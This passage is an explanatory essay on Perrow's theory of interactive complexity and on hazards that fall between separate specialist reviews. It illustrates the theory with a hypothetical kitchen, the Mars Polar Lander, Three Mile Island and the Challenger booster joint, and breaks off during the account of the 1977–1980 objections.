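# Interactive complexity and hazards that fall between specialist reviewers

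## Why separate reviews can each pass and the whole still fail

Interactive complexity is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for how much the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. It matters for safety review because organisations rarely examine a large system as a whole. Instead, structural engineers check the structure, electricians check the wiring, programmers check the software, and each group approves its own piece. A competent specialist can find a hazard within one piece, but it may be nobody's job to look for hazards caused by one piece affecting another.

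In a hypothetical café kitchen, a gas water heater draws its air from the room and sends its exhaust up a flue by natural draught. A gas fitter tests both and certifies that the heater burns cleanly and the flue draws well. Two years later the owner adds a powerful extractor hood over the stove, and a ventilation engineer certifies that its airflow meets the specification. On a cold morning the cook shuts the windows and turns the hood to full. The hood removes air faster than the gaps around the doors let it in, so the pressure in the room drops and the flow in the flue reverses, bringing carbon monoxide into the kitchen. Neither device has a fault, and both certificates are accurate. Finding the danger would have required a test of a few minutes with the heater lit, the hood running and the windows shut, but neither trade was responsible for it.

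### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that he came to the subject in 1979 through a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, mines and dams, and sorted these systems by two properties.

MIT engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown at one station cuts off the supply of parts to the next, and everyone on the floor can see why. In a complex system such as a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may warm another. If the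 heat exchanger between them fails, both stages go wrong at once, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed other marks of a complex system: parts packed close together, controls that act on one another, feedback loops, and instruments from which operators must infer what they cannot observe. In his book, he added that people in linear systems tend to have less specialised jobs, so they understand one another's work and are more likely to recognise an interaction when it happens. On this view, specialisation is part of what makes a system complex to the people inside it.

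The other property is coupling, which is how little slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay, and its staff can improvise a substitute for whatever is missing.

Perrow crossed the two properties to make a chart with four cells, and placed a couple of dozen kinds of system on it. One from each cell:

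| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

When part of a dam gives way, engineers may understand the failure but be unable to stop it. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but another teacher can cover for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A post office has neither problem, while a nuclear plant has both, so trouble can spread before the operators understand it. Perrow expected system accidents in systems of this last kind. A system's position can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow did not measure these positions, and he conceded in a footnote that known accident records may have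 influenced where he placed systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes this weakness at length.

Perrow also drew an organisational dilemma from the chart. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole, but complex systems need local discretion, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He saw no clear way to have both without a massive redesign. Reviewers face much the same problem, because the person who knows a valve best rarely knows how it affects everything else.

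### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow divided systems into four levels by size: a valve is a part, a steam generator made of many parts is a unit, the secondary cooling circuit is a subsystem, and the whole plant is the system. He called an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or unit, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system. In a component failure accident, one or more components fail and the consequences follow a sequence that the designers anticipated. *Normal Accidents* describes a system accident as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", which the people in charge cannot understand for some critical period. Both kinds of accident begin with something breaking, but they differ in whether designers and properly trained operators could have foreseen what followed.

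Perrow used "normal" in his title to mean that such accidents are an inherent property of certain systems. He thought them rare, though the word has misled people about how often they happen. He estimated that American nuclear operators filed about 3,000 event reports a year. About 90 per cent described incidents, leaving about 300 accidents, of which perhaps 5 or 10 per cent were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most one report in a hundred. These are one scholar's rough judgements about one industry, but he had more reason than anyone to put the figure high.

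Perrow also classed few famous disasters as system accidents. *Accidents, Normal* describes component failure accidents as preventable and vastly more frequent than system accidents. Perrow excluded the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill from the category of system accidents because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. In 2012 he also excluded Fukushima, whose operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He reserved the term for accidents that happen even though everyone has tried very hard to be safe. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, criticises the theory for being this narrow. The narrow definition is still useful for studying divided review, because a given disaster is more likely to have happened because somebody did a job badly, and the claim that every job was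 done well and the danger lay between them needs its own evidence.

Perrow's definition is too narrow in one respect, because it requires failures, and nothing in the café kitchen failed. Leveson and colleagues give the real example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost during its descent in December 1999. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the software was supposed to shut off the descent engines. The jolt of the legs unfolding, still high above the ground, could produce a brief false signal. According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the software accepted such a signal as a landing if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The engines would then have stopped too early and the lander would have fallen. Leveson and colleagues stress that this noise was normal and expected, that the legs and the software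 both behaved as their requirements specified, and that the designers had failed to account for the effect of one on the other. The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this explanation rests on ground tests of similar equipment, and the investigators could not exclude other causes.

The same paper finds this pattern among people as well as machines. It draws on safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made the decisions about vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship. Each decision could be correct given what its maker knew, but none of them knew how their decisions would combine. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of a system and not of a component. For example, whether a valve is safe depends on what surrounds it, even though an engineer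 can establish how reliably it opens and shuts by examining the valve alone.

### Counting the pairs

When reviewers divide up a system, most pairs of parts can end up split between two reviewers. A system of 100 parts contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If ten reviewers take ten parts each, each reviewer covers 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so all ten cover 450. The other 4,500 pairs, or 91 per cent, join parts reviewed by different people. With five reviewers and twenty parts each, the reviewers cover 950 pairs, and 4,000 (81 per cent) are still split between two people.

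If *n* parts are divided equally among *k* reviewers, the share of pairs whose two parts go to different reviewers is *n*(*k* − 1) / [*k*(*n* − 1)]. For a large system this is close to 1 − 1/*k*, so it depends mainly on the number of reviewers rather than the size of the system. Even with two reviewers, slightly more than half of all pairs are split between them.

Separate reviews cover an even smaller share of three-part combinations. There are 161,700 such combinations among 100 parts. Each of ten reviewers covers 120 of them, or 1,200 in all, which leaves 160,500 that cross a boundary between reviewers. In 120,000 of those, the three parts belong to three different reviewers, so a meeting between any two would still lack some of the relevant knowledge. Perrow counted four interacting failures at Three Mile Island.

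| Reviewers | Parts each | Pairs that cross | Triples that cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,500 (51%) | 122,500 (76%) |
| 5 | 20 | 4,000 (81%) | 156,000 (96%) |
| 10 | 10 | 4,500 (91%) | 160,500 (99%) |
| 20 | 5 | 4,750 (96%) | 161,500 (99.9%) |

Dividing a system among more reviewers is attractive because a reviewer with five parts can know them far better than one with fifty. The table shows how much coverage of interactions between parts is lost as a result, assuming every pair of parts matters equally.

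### Why most of those pairs are harmless

That assumption is far from true. Most parts of most systems have nothing to do with one another. In the classic statement of this point, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon imagines a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that split each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the building is almost the same temperature throughout.

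Simon writes the building as a table of numbers, where *r*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If each room's cubicles are listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

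He thought that much of the world has this structure, and that departments in an organisation work much like the walls. He also proposed the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, and that a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. This is the best argument for dividing a review. Sensible managers draw the boundaries around things that affect one another strongly, which keeps most of the important interactions within somebody's remit.

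Suppose that only 50 of the 4,950 pairs interact strongly enough to be dangerous. If the parts were assigned to ten reviewers at random, about 45 of the 50 would cross a boundary. If managers drew the boundaries well, perhaps five would. That is far fewer than the 4,500 pairs that cross boundaries in total, and a good chief engineer might name most of the five from memory. Dividing a review therefore relies on the assumption that, in Simon's terms, ε is small.

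The bet can fail where a strong interaction crosses the boundary from the start. Simon found an exception in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, and he had to adjust his scheme to account for it. A shared power supply or sensor is similarly linked to many parts of a machine. Simon also observed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances, so physical closeness becomes a poor guide to what affects what. A few such links can be enough to make the bet fail. Perrow's book suggests that systems prone to system accidents may have 90 per cent linear interactions, compared with 99 per cent in ordinary systems.

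Later changes can also create strong interactions between parts that were reviewed separately. The café's gas fitter had none to find, because the owner bought the hood after the fitter had finished. The boundaries between reviewers usually date from an earlier version of the design, and a new part may interact with others across them. Interactions can also change in strength without any change in the parts. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) points to non-linear causes as a problem for near-decomposability, and the café's hood is an example. At half speed it has no noticeable effect on the flue, but at full speed with the windows shut it reverses the flow in the flue, so someone who measured the interaction in ordinary use would have judged it negligible.

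Paperwork can then hide hazards missed at the boundaries between reviews. Simon remarks that an outline can show the relations among major parts and within each part, but has no place for a detailed relation between a subpart of one and a subpart of another, which is likely to get lost. A safety file with one chapter per discipline is an outline of this kind. Perrow recommended in 2012 that systems be built from modules, partly because engineers can test modules independently and need not test the whole, but this does not remove the problem. The advice is sound as long as the modules stay isolated from one another, and testing a single module does not show whether they do.

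### Three questions to ask of an accident

An accident in a divided system can mean that a specialist did poor work, that the danger lay between specialists who did good work, or some mixture of the two. Three questions help to tell these apart:

1. Was each review sound by its own standard?
2. Did the harm come from an interaction?
3. Was anyone responsible for that interaction?

To judge whether a review was sound, one needs to know what the reviewer's field required at the time and what evidence the reviewer had. Hindsight is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release. Afterwards they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. If a specialist missed something that the ordinary standard of the field would have caught, the remedy was better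 specialist work, and the accident is weak evidence about gaps between specialties. The case is harder when the standard itself omits the interaction. The Mars lander's programmers met their specification, but nobody had written a requirement that the software discard false signals before it relied on the leg sensors.

Asking whether one part would still have been dangerous without the other helps show whether the harm came from an interaction. The heater is harmless without the hood, whereas a cracked dam can fail on its own. Nearly every accident passes from one part to another at some stage, so a chain of events is little evidence of an interaction. The harm came from an interaction if the parts were dangerous only in combination, or if they combined in a way that nobody had anticipated.

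There may have been no one responsible for finding the danger, someone responsible who missed it, or someone who saw it but could not get others to act. Only the first is a true gap between reviewers. The aviation note *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* observes that the interface through which two parts interact can properly be counted as a part itself. Once an organisation assigns that interface to an integrating reviewer, a person or team responsible for how the parts behave together, a missed interaction becomes an ordinary failure of review. In the kitchen example, both reviews were sound, the harm came from an interaction, and nobody was responsible for that interaction. The Mars Polar Lander is a less clear case than its reputation suggests. Its engineers did test the lander as a system, and that test should have revealed the false signal. But a design error had left the touchdown sensors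 wrongly wired for the test, and nobody repeated it with the wiring corrected.

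## Three Mile Island, 1979: a warning left between two departments

More than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, engineers at the company that made the reactor had described the danger in memos. Perrow used the accident as the basis for his theory that some dangers cannot be found in advance. Whether the memos refute his reading of the accident depends on what went wrong in the control room and why nobody acted on the warning.

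### The morning of 28 March

The reactor had two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit, under enough pressure to keep it liquid, carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There it boiled the water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. If the secondary circuit stopped, it could no longer remove heat from the primary circuit.

Water stopped flowing in the secondary circuit at about four in the morning. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (chaired by John Kemeny, reported October 1979) thought the trouble probably began in the condensate polishers, which clean the circuit's water and had been causing problems for eighteen months. The main feedwater pumps and the turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started, but the valves on their lines were shut, perhaps since a test two days before, so no water reached the steam generators.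 A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown the valves were shut. Steam generators of this design can boil dry in two or three minutes, and eight minutes passed before an operator opened the valves.

Meanwhile the primary circuit heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of the pressure out, and the reactor shut itself down. Shutdown ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and still needs cooling. The response was normal for the first thirteen seconds, according to a chronology that Hamilton wrote at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water through it.

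The plant's owners had installed a control room light for this valve after it stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close. The signal had been sent, so the operators believed the valve had closed. A hot pipe downstream would normally have indicated an open valve, but this valve had leaked for weeks and the pipe was already hot. The company's procedure required operators to shut a second valve, the block valve, whenever the pipe passed 130°F, and they had not done so.

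An emergency system then began pumping water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. They were watching the level in the pressurizer, a tank on the primary circuit that normally holds a cushion of steam above its water. They had been trained to avoid "going solid", which means filling the tank completely and losing the cushion that protects the pipes from surges in pressure. They also read the level as a sign of how full the whole circuit was, since no instrument measured the water over the core. But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was emptying.

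More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them fell an hour and a half behind. After more than two hours, someone who had just arrived worked out that the relief valve might be open, and the crew shut the block valve. By then much of the core had been uncovered. The commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and later examination showed that about half the core had melted. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the primary circuit.

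### Perrow's reading

Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's maker, told a press conference two months later that one valve had failed and that the operators had then failed to follow the correct procedure. Perrow rejected that account in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He later counted four failures: the polishers, the shut emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these. Together, the failures produced conflicting readings, with pressure falling in the reactor while water rose in the pressurizer. Even a Babcock and Wilcox official who blamed the operators described the indicators' behavior as "a mysterious performance".

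Perrow thought that better training would not have solved this. Operators trained only for accidents that the designers had planned for, which generally started from one main failure. Failures can combine in a nearly limitless number of ways, so no course could cover them all. When the operators faced a strange combination, they interpreted it as something familiar. They also had good reason to doubt their instruments, because several were faulty. When hydrogen from the overheated core burned and the pressure in the building jumped, they attributed the reading to a bad instrument.

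On this view, cutting the emergency cooling became an error only once people understood what had been happening. The Essex Corporation, a consultant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), came close to agreeing, tracing the operators' mistakes to equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures and training. The President's Commission also criticised all of these, but it added a finding that is difficult for Perrow's argument. If the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would have survived even with the relief valve open. Although the sequence of failures was tangled, the loss of the core therefore depended on one decision, the same one the earlier memos had been about.

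### What happened to the memos

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same maker as Three Mile Island's. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The core was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the crew shut the block valve after about twenty minutes.

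Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. On 1 November he wrote to managers in several departments, suggesting that the company was giving its customers too little guidance on emergency cooling. Only Frank Walters replied. He worked in Nuclear Service, the department that dealt with customers, and said the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly, given how the company had trained them.

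Bert Dunn, who was in charge of analysing emergency cooling, then took up the question. In a memo of 9 February 1978 he wrote that if the same thing happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would be uncovered and the fuel damaged. He wanted operators to leave the pumps on until they had confirmed that the water in the reactor was safely below boiling point. A week later, after discussing it with the service side, he accepted a simpler wording and thought the matter was settled.

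The instruction did not go out because Nuclear Service worried that operators who followed it would fill the pressurizer. On 3 August one of its managers, Donald Hallman, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, the manager of Plant Integration, a unit on the engineering side. Hallman asked whether a full pressurizer could cause a pressure surge and damage the piping. He explained that his department had not told any plants to change their practice because it could not answer this question, and asked Plant Integration to decide how operators should use the pumps.

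Karrasch later said that he had given the memo to two subordinates, neither of whom remembered seeing it. Months went by. Finally Walters met Karrasch at a water cooler and asked about it, and Karrasch said something to the effect that it was okay, there was no problem. As Perrow tells it, Walters was left wondering whether this meant no problem with filling the pressurizer or no problem with uncovering the core. He did not pursue it. (Perrow's account places Karrasch in customer service, which hides the direction in which the question had travelled.)

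Each department had a reason for doing nothing. Dunn believed the service side had what it needed, while Nuclear Service was waiting for a ruling from Plant Integration. Karrasch told the commission that the matter had been a low priority for his office, behind work required by new NRC safety standards. The training department had assured the engineers that operators already knew not to cut the cooling during a leak, although the Davis-Besse operators had just cut it. Hallman's question had gone unanswered for almost eight months when the operators at Three Mile Island faced the same choice.

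People outside the company had also seen the danger. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analysed how operators might respond to a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure. Babcock and Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to reply. An NRC official made a similar point in January 1978. Neither the company nor the NRC warned the plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's reactors before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

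### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that the accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures, above all in passing on information, readily explain it. If Hopkins is right, Perrow's already narrow theory would lose its model case. Hopkins also thinks the theory grew from a wish to shift blame away from front-line operators, but explaining the accident by management failures does that equally well.

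Perrow had responded to the argument based on the memos twenty years before. He wrote that everyone at Babcock and Wilcox did what they were supposed to do and had assigned the wrong priority "only in retrospect". Large technical organisations constantly produce alerts, memos and incident reports, nearly all about things that never lead to harm. After an accident, investigators search the files until they find a document that looks like an ignored warning. Had every plant, laboratory and supplier passed on every worry, he argued, the volume would have overwhelmed operators. An operator would also have had to remember the right memo years later and recognise that the accident was the kind it described.

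The point about hindsight is serious. Judging it properly would require knowing how many other equally grave memos were circulating at Babcock and Wilcox in 1978 and came to nothing, and nobody seems to have counted them. But Dunn's memo was unusual. It described an event that had already happened, explained why the next one could be far worse, and proposed a specific instruction. His colleagues disagreed with it for a stated reason and sent the disagreement to someone who could resolve it, rather than overlooking it among other memos. The company could have passed on that one instruction without passing on everything else.

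Three Mile Island also fits Perrow's own criteria poorly. He reserved the label of system accident for cases where everyone had tried hard to be safe, yet he conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The commission's findings support this. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The company had revised the test procedure for the emergency feedwater valves in a way that violated the plant's technical specifications, and no one had noticed. Perrow fell back on the claim that an accident would have happened eventually even with a diligent operator, which may be true but cannot be established from this accident.

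Several specialist reviews were unsound by the standards of the time. The NRC required quality assurance only for equipment classed as "safety-related", which included neither the relief valve nor the polishers. Its licensing reviews concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 study for its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as harmful. The President's Commission concluded from that study's figures that an accident like this one "should have been expected" within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

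The dispute inside Babcock and Wilcox was different, because both sides had a point. Dunn, whose field was core cooling, was right about the core, and Nuclear Service was right to ask what a full pressurizer would do to the pipes. Perrow reports that the instructions the company issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and that the company revised them back towards the old ones. Deciding how long to run the pumps meant weighing one specialty's hazard against another's. The company had a unit for such questions, Plant Integration, which was an integrating reviewer in the sense used for the café kitchen. The question reached that unit, but the gap opened because nobody there answered it and Nuclear Service kept the old instruction in force while it waited.

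### Organisations that run dangerous systems safely

If better management could have prevented Three Mile Island, perhaps it can prevent such accidents in general. A group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick made roughly this argument against Perrow. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, among them two US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams. Roberts proposed that an organisation belonged in this category if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not.

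*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the school's central belief, that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The researchers found that leaders in these organisations put safety first, that staff trained constantly and studied near misses, and that more than one person checked anything critical. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing planes, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing. The carriers seemed to resolve Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, because they had a strict chain of command but still let the person nearest the danger act.

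Leveson and colleagues think the example of calling off a landing proves less than it seems to. Calling off a landing is nearly always safe, because the aircraft climbs back into empty sky. But at a busy airport, the pilot may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, which the pilot cannot see and has no authority over. Local judgement works when there is a safe option that does not depend on the rest of the system. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option, because they believed that more water would threaten the pipes and less would threaten the core.

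The same authors object that the school's researchers chose organisations for their good records and then credited those records to whatever practices they found there. The researchers themselves reported that these organisations had almost complete technical knowledge of what they were doing. The organisations had also changed slowly, over decades. Dulac and colleagues add that air traffic control is loosely coupled, because it has separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft, so its record fits Perrow's theory quite well.

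Sagan, in *The limits of safety* (1993), put the two theories to a harder test, the record of American nuclear weapons. The military had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident, so if the high-reliability school was right anywhere, it should have been right there. He found bombers that crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that led radar operators to believe an attack had begun. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another incident from that crisis. When the alert began, an Atlas missile stood ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base and then launched the test missile as scheduled, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for the start of a war.

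One of Sagan's cases concerns two safeguards that could have failed together. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. Bombers circled there so that, if the radar's signal was lost, a crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the B-52 had hit the radar station, the signal and the crew's reports would have stopped at the same moment, much as they would in a Soviet attack. The bomber patrol, meant as a safeguard, had therefore created a new way to trigger a false alarm. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and added that the organisations involved often failed to learn from such events because they had self-interested reasons not to look closely. Perrow welcomed the book as bringing accident theory "much closer to maturity".

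No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, however, and Leveson and colleagues remark that one can read Sagan's stories as evidence of either luck or robust defences. Perrow's later reply makes it harder to choose between those readings. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, report his position that normal accidents are inevitable in certain systems whether or not people follow high-reliability practices. If such accidents are also very rare, decades of safe operation cannot count against the theory. Nobody can test the theory without a more precise measure of complexity and coupling.

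### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson argues that both sides mistakenly treat safety as the same thing as reliability. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. Leveson and colleagues note that the calculated average time between failures for nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design is 10,000 years.

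The confusion affects which accidents count as system accidents. Perrow requires several failures that interact. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), classes accidents with multiple and cascading failures as component failure accidents, and reserves "system accident" for harm that arises from the interactions themselves. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The plant's engineers had told the programmers to make the computer hold every setting steady if a fault appeared anywhere in the plant. A gearbox signalled low oil just after the computer had added catalyst and before it had increased the flow of cooling water. As instructed, the computer held the flow where it was, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents.

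Three Mile Island had elements of both kinds. The relief valve failed in the ordinary sense. The indicator light, which Perrow counts as a failure, worked as designed, showing the command sent to the valve. An inspector who tested the light against its specification would have passed it. The fault lay in what operators would conclude from the light when the valve did not respond to the command, and an inspector could find that only by considering the light, the valve and the operators together.

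Leveson and colleagues also dispute Perrow's chart of industries. It places airliners and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, although both have very good safety records, and mining in a safer part, although mining has historically killed many people. They attribute this partly to Perrow's rating of whole industries. How complex and tightly coupled a plant is depends on its particular design, which engineers can change.

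Perrow is pessimistic because he claims that safety measures add complexity and so cause new accidents. Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra protective devices, does this. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they consider redundancy among the least effective ways to make a system safer. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the connection between two parts.

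Perrow's 1981 article contains an example of this but doesn't draw the conclusion. Before the accident, Babcock and Wilcox reactors could keep running when the turbine stopped. This avoided expensive downtime but relied on the relief valve to limit the rise in pressure. After discussions with the NRC, the company changed its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did. The plants lost some operating time but depended less on a valve that had stuck open at least ten times.

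## Challenger, 1986: the O-ring joint

Engineers also described the danger in memos eight years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. The Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry led by former Secretary of State William Rogers, investigated the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) blamed a joint design that was "unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors". One contractor and one NASA project office were responsible for nearly all of those factors, so the danger may not have lain between specialties, even though the factors acted on one another.

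### How the joint worked

The shuttle's two boosters burned solid fuel inside steel cases. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, made the boosters in Utah and sent them in segments by rail to the launch site in Florida, where crews stacked four to make each rocket. NASA called the three joints between these segments field joints.

At a field joint, a tongue called the tang, on the lower rim of one segment, slid into a slot called the clevis, on the upper rim of the segment below. Steel pins held the two together. Gas from the burning fuel could still escape around the tang, so Thiokol fitted two O-rings, loops of rubber about a quarter of an inch thick that ran round the booster. The primary ring sat nearer the fuel, with the secondary ring behind it as a backup. Putty filled the gap in the insulation on the fuel side and kept the heat off the rubber.

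Gas pressure had to push the rings into place within a fraction of a second. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to drive the putty along the gap like a piston, compressing the air ahead of it and forcing the primary ring across its groove into the space between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the pressure was supposed to move the backup ring in the same way.

Thiokol also put a small port in the case that opened into the space between the rings. After stacking the segments, the crew pumped gas through the port to see whether the rings held pressure. The NASA officials who chose Thiokol in 1973 praised this leak check because it made the joint more reliable and saved the cost of pressurising the whole motor.

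### How the parts affected one another

Thiokol's engineers expected ignition pressure to press the tang and clevis together. When they filled a case with pressurized water in 1977, the two moved apart. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explains that the joint was thicker and stiffer than the walls on either side, so the walls bulged outwards and bent the joint open, an effect engineers called joint rotation. In the kind of joint that failed on Challenger, the gap at the primary ring could widen by 0.029 inches in about 0.6 seconds.

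A squeezed ring can follow a widening gap only if it springs back fast enough, and cold rubber springs back slowly. The Rogers Commission found that an O-ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F. The fit of the segments mattered as well. If the gap started at only 0.004 inches, the metal squeezed the ring until it filled its groove, leaving no room for gas to get behind it and push. In small-scale tests at 25°F, rings with this tight fit failed to seal, while rings that started with a gap of 0.020 inches usually sealed. The tight fit did little harm above 55°F. Challenger's joint probably had the tight fit, because NASA reused segments to save money and these had grown slightly in earlier flights.

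The leak check added another interaction. It pushed the primary ring the wrong way, towards the fuel, so the ring had to cross its whole groove at ignition. The putty could also hold back the test gas by itself, hiding a faulty ring. To rule this out, Thiokol and NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, enough to blow through the putty. The gas left holes in the putty, typically an inch wide, and at ignition each hole could focus a jet of hot gas on one spot of the primary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed under questioning that the test could cause the damage that worried him most.

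The Rogers Commission reported one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, when crews tested these joints at 50 or 100 psi, and damage on 56 per cent of missions after they raised the pressure to 200 psi. But the Commission's table of flights shows damaged field joints on six of the fifteen flights between the increase and Challenger, or 40 per cent. The 56 per cent figure matches the number of damaged joints, including Challenger's, divided by sixteen flights.

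The corrected increase is still weak evidence by itself. NASA lost one early pair of boosters at sea, which leaves damage on one of eight early flights and six of fifteen later ones. If damage had been spread at random across all these flights, the early group would have had one damaged flight or none about one time in five. NASA had also switched to a different putty in the summer of 1983, months before the change in pressure. The pattern is clearer in the joints where the nozzle met the case, which were damaged on 12 per cent of flights at 50 psi, 56 per cent at 100 and 88 per cent at 200.

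Holes in the putty let the gas reach the ring sooner, which helped the ring to seal but also burned it. Intact putty could hold the gas back until the gap had already opened. In one test at 75°F, damp putty held back the pressure for 530 milliseconds, and similar putty at 20°F did so for 1.9 seconds. An engineer could not have determined the right test pressure by studying the ring or the putty alone.

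On the morning of the launch, the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. The pull of a nearby strut, which joined the booster to the shuttle's external fuel tank, widened the joint's gap by a further 10 to 20 per cent. Less than a second after ignition, cameras recorded smoke puffing from the joint about three times a second, roughly the rate at which the boosters flexed. The smoke stopped, perhaps because burnt debris plugged the leak. A flame appeared at 58 seconds and breached the liquid hydrogen tank. Challenger's other five field joints had similar combinations of fit and temperature, but none burned through.

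### The objections of 1977 to 1980

Thiokol and Marshall disagreed about joint rotation from the start. In the 1977 test, Thiokol's engineers put the same rings through twenty pressure cycles, and the rings leaked only in the last few. The engineers took this as evidence that the joint was sound, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought it showed that the joint needed a new design. He wrote in October 1977 that leaving it unchanged was "unacceptable".

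Ray then wrote two memos that his superior, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and added that rotation could lift the backup ring clear of the metal it was supposed to seal against. The Rogers Commission found no reply to Miller, and no sign that Thiokol received either memo. In February 1979 Ray took the test results to two O-ring manufacturers. People at one of them thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than its makers had intended, and suggested a different type of seal.

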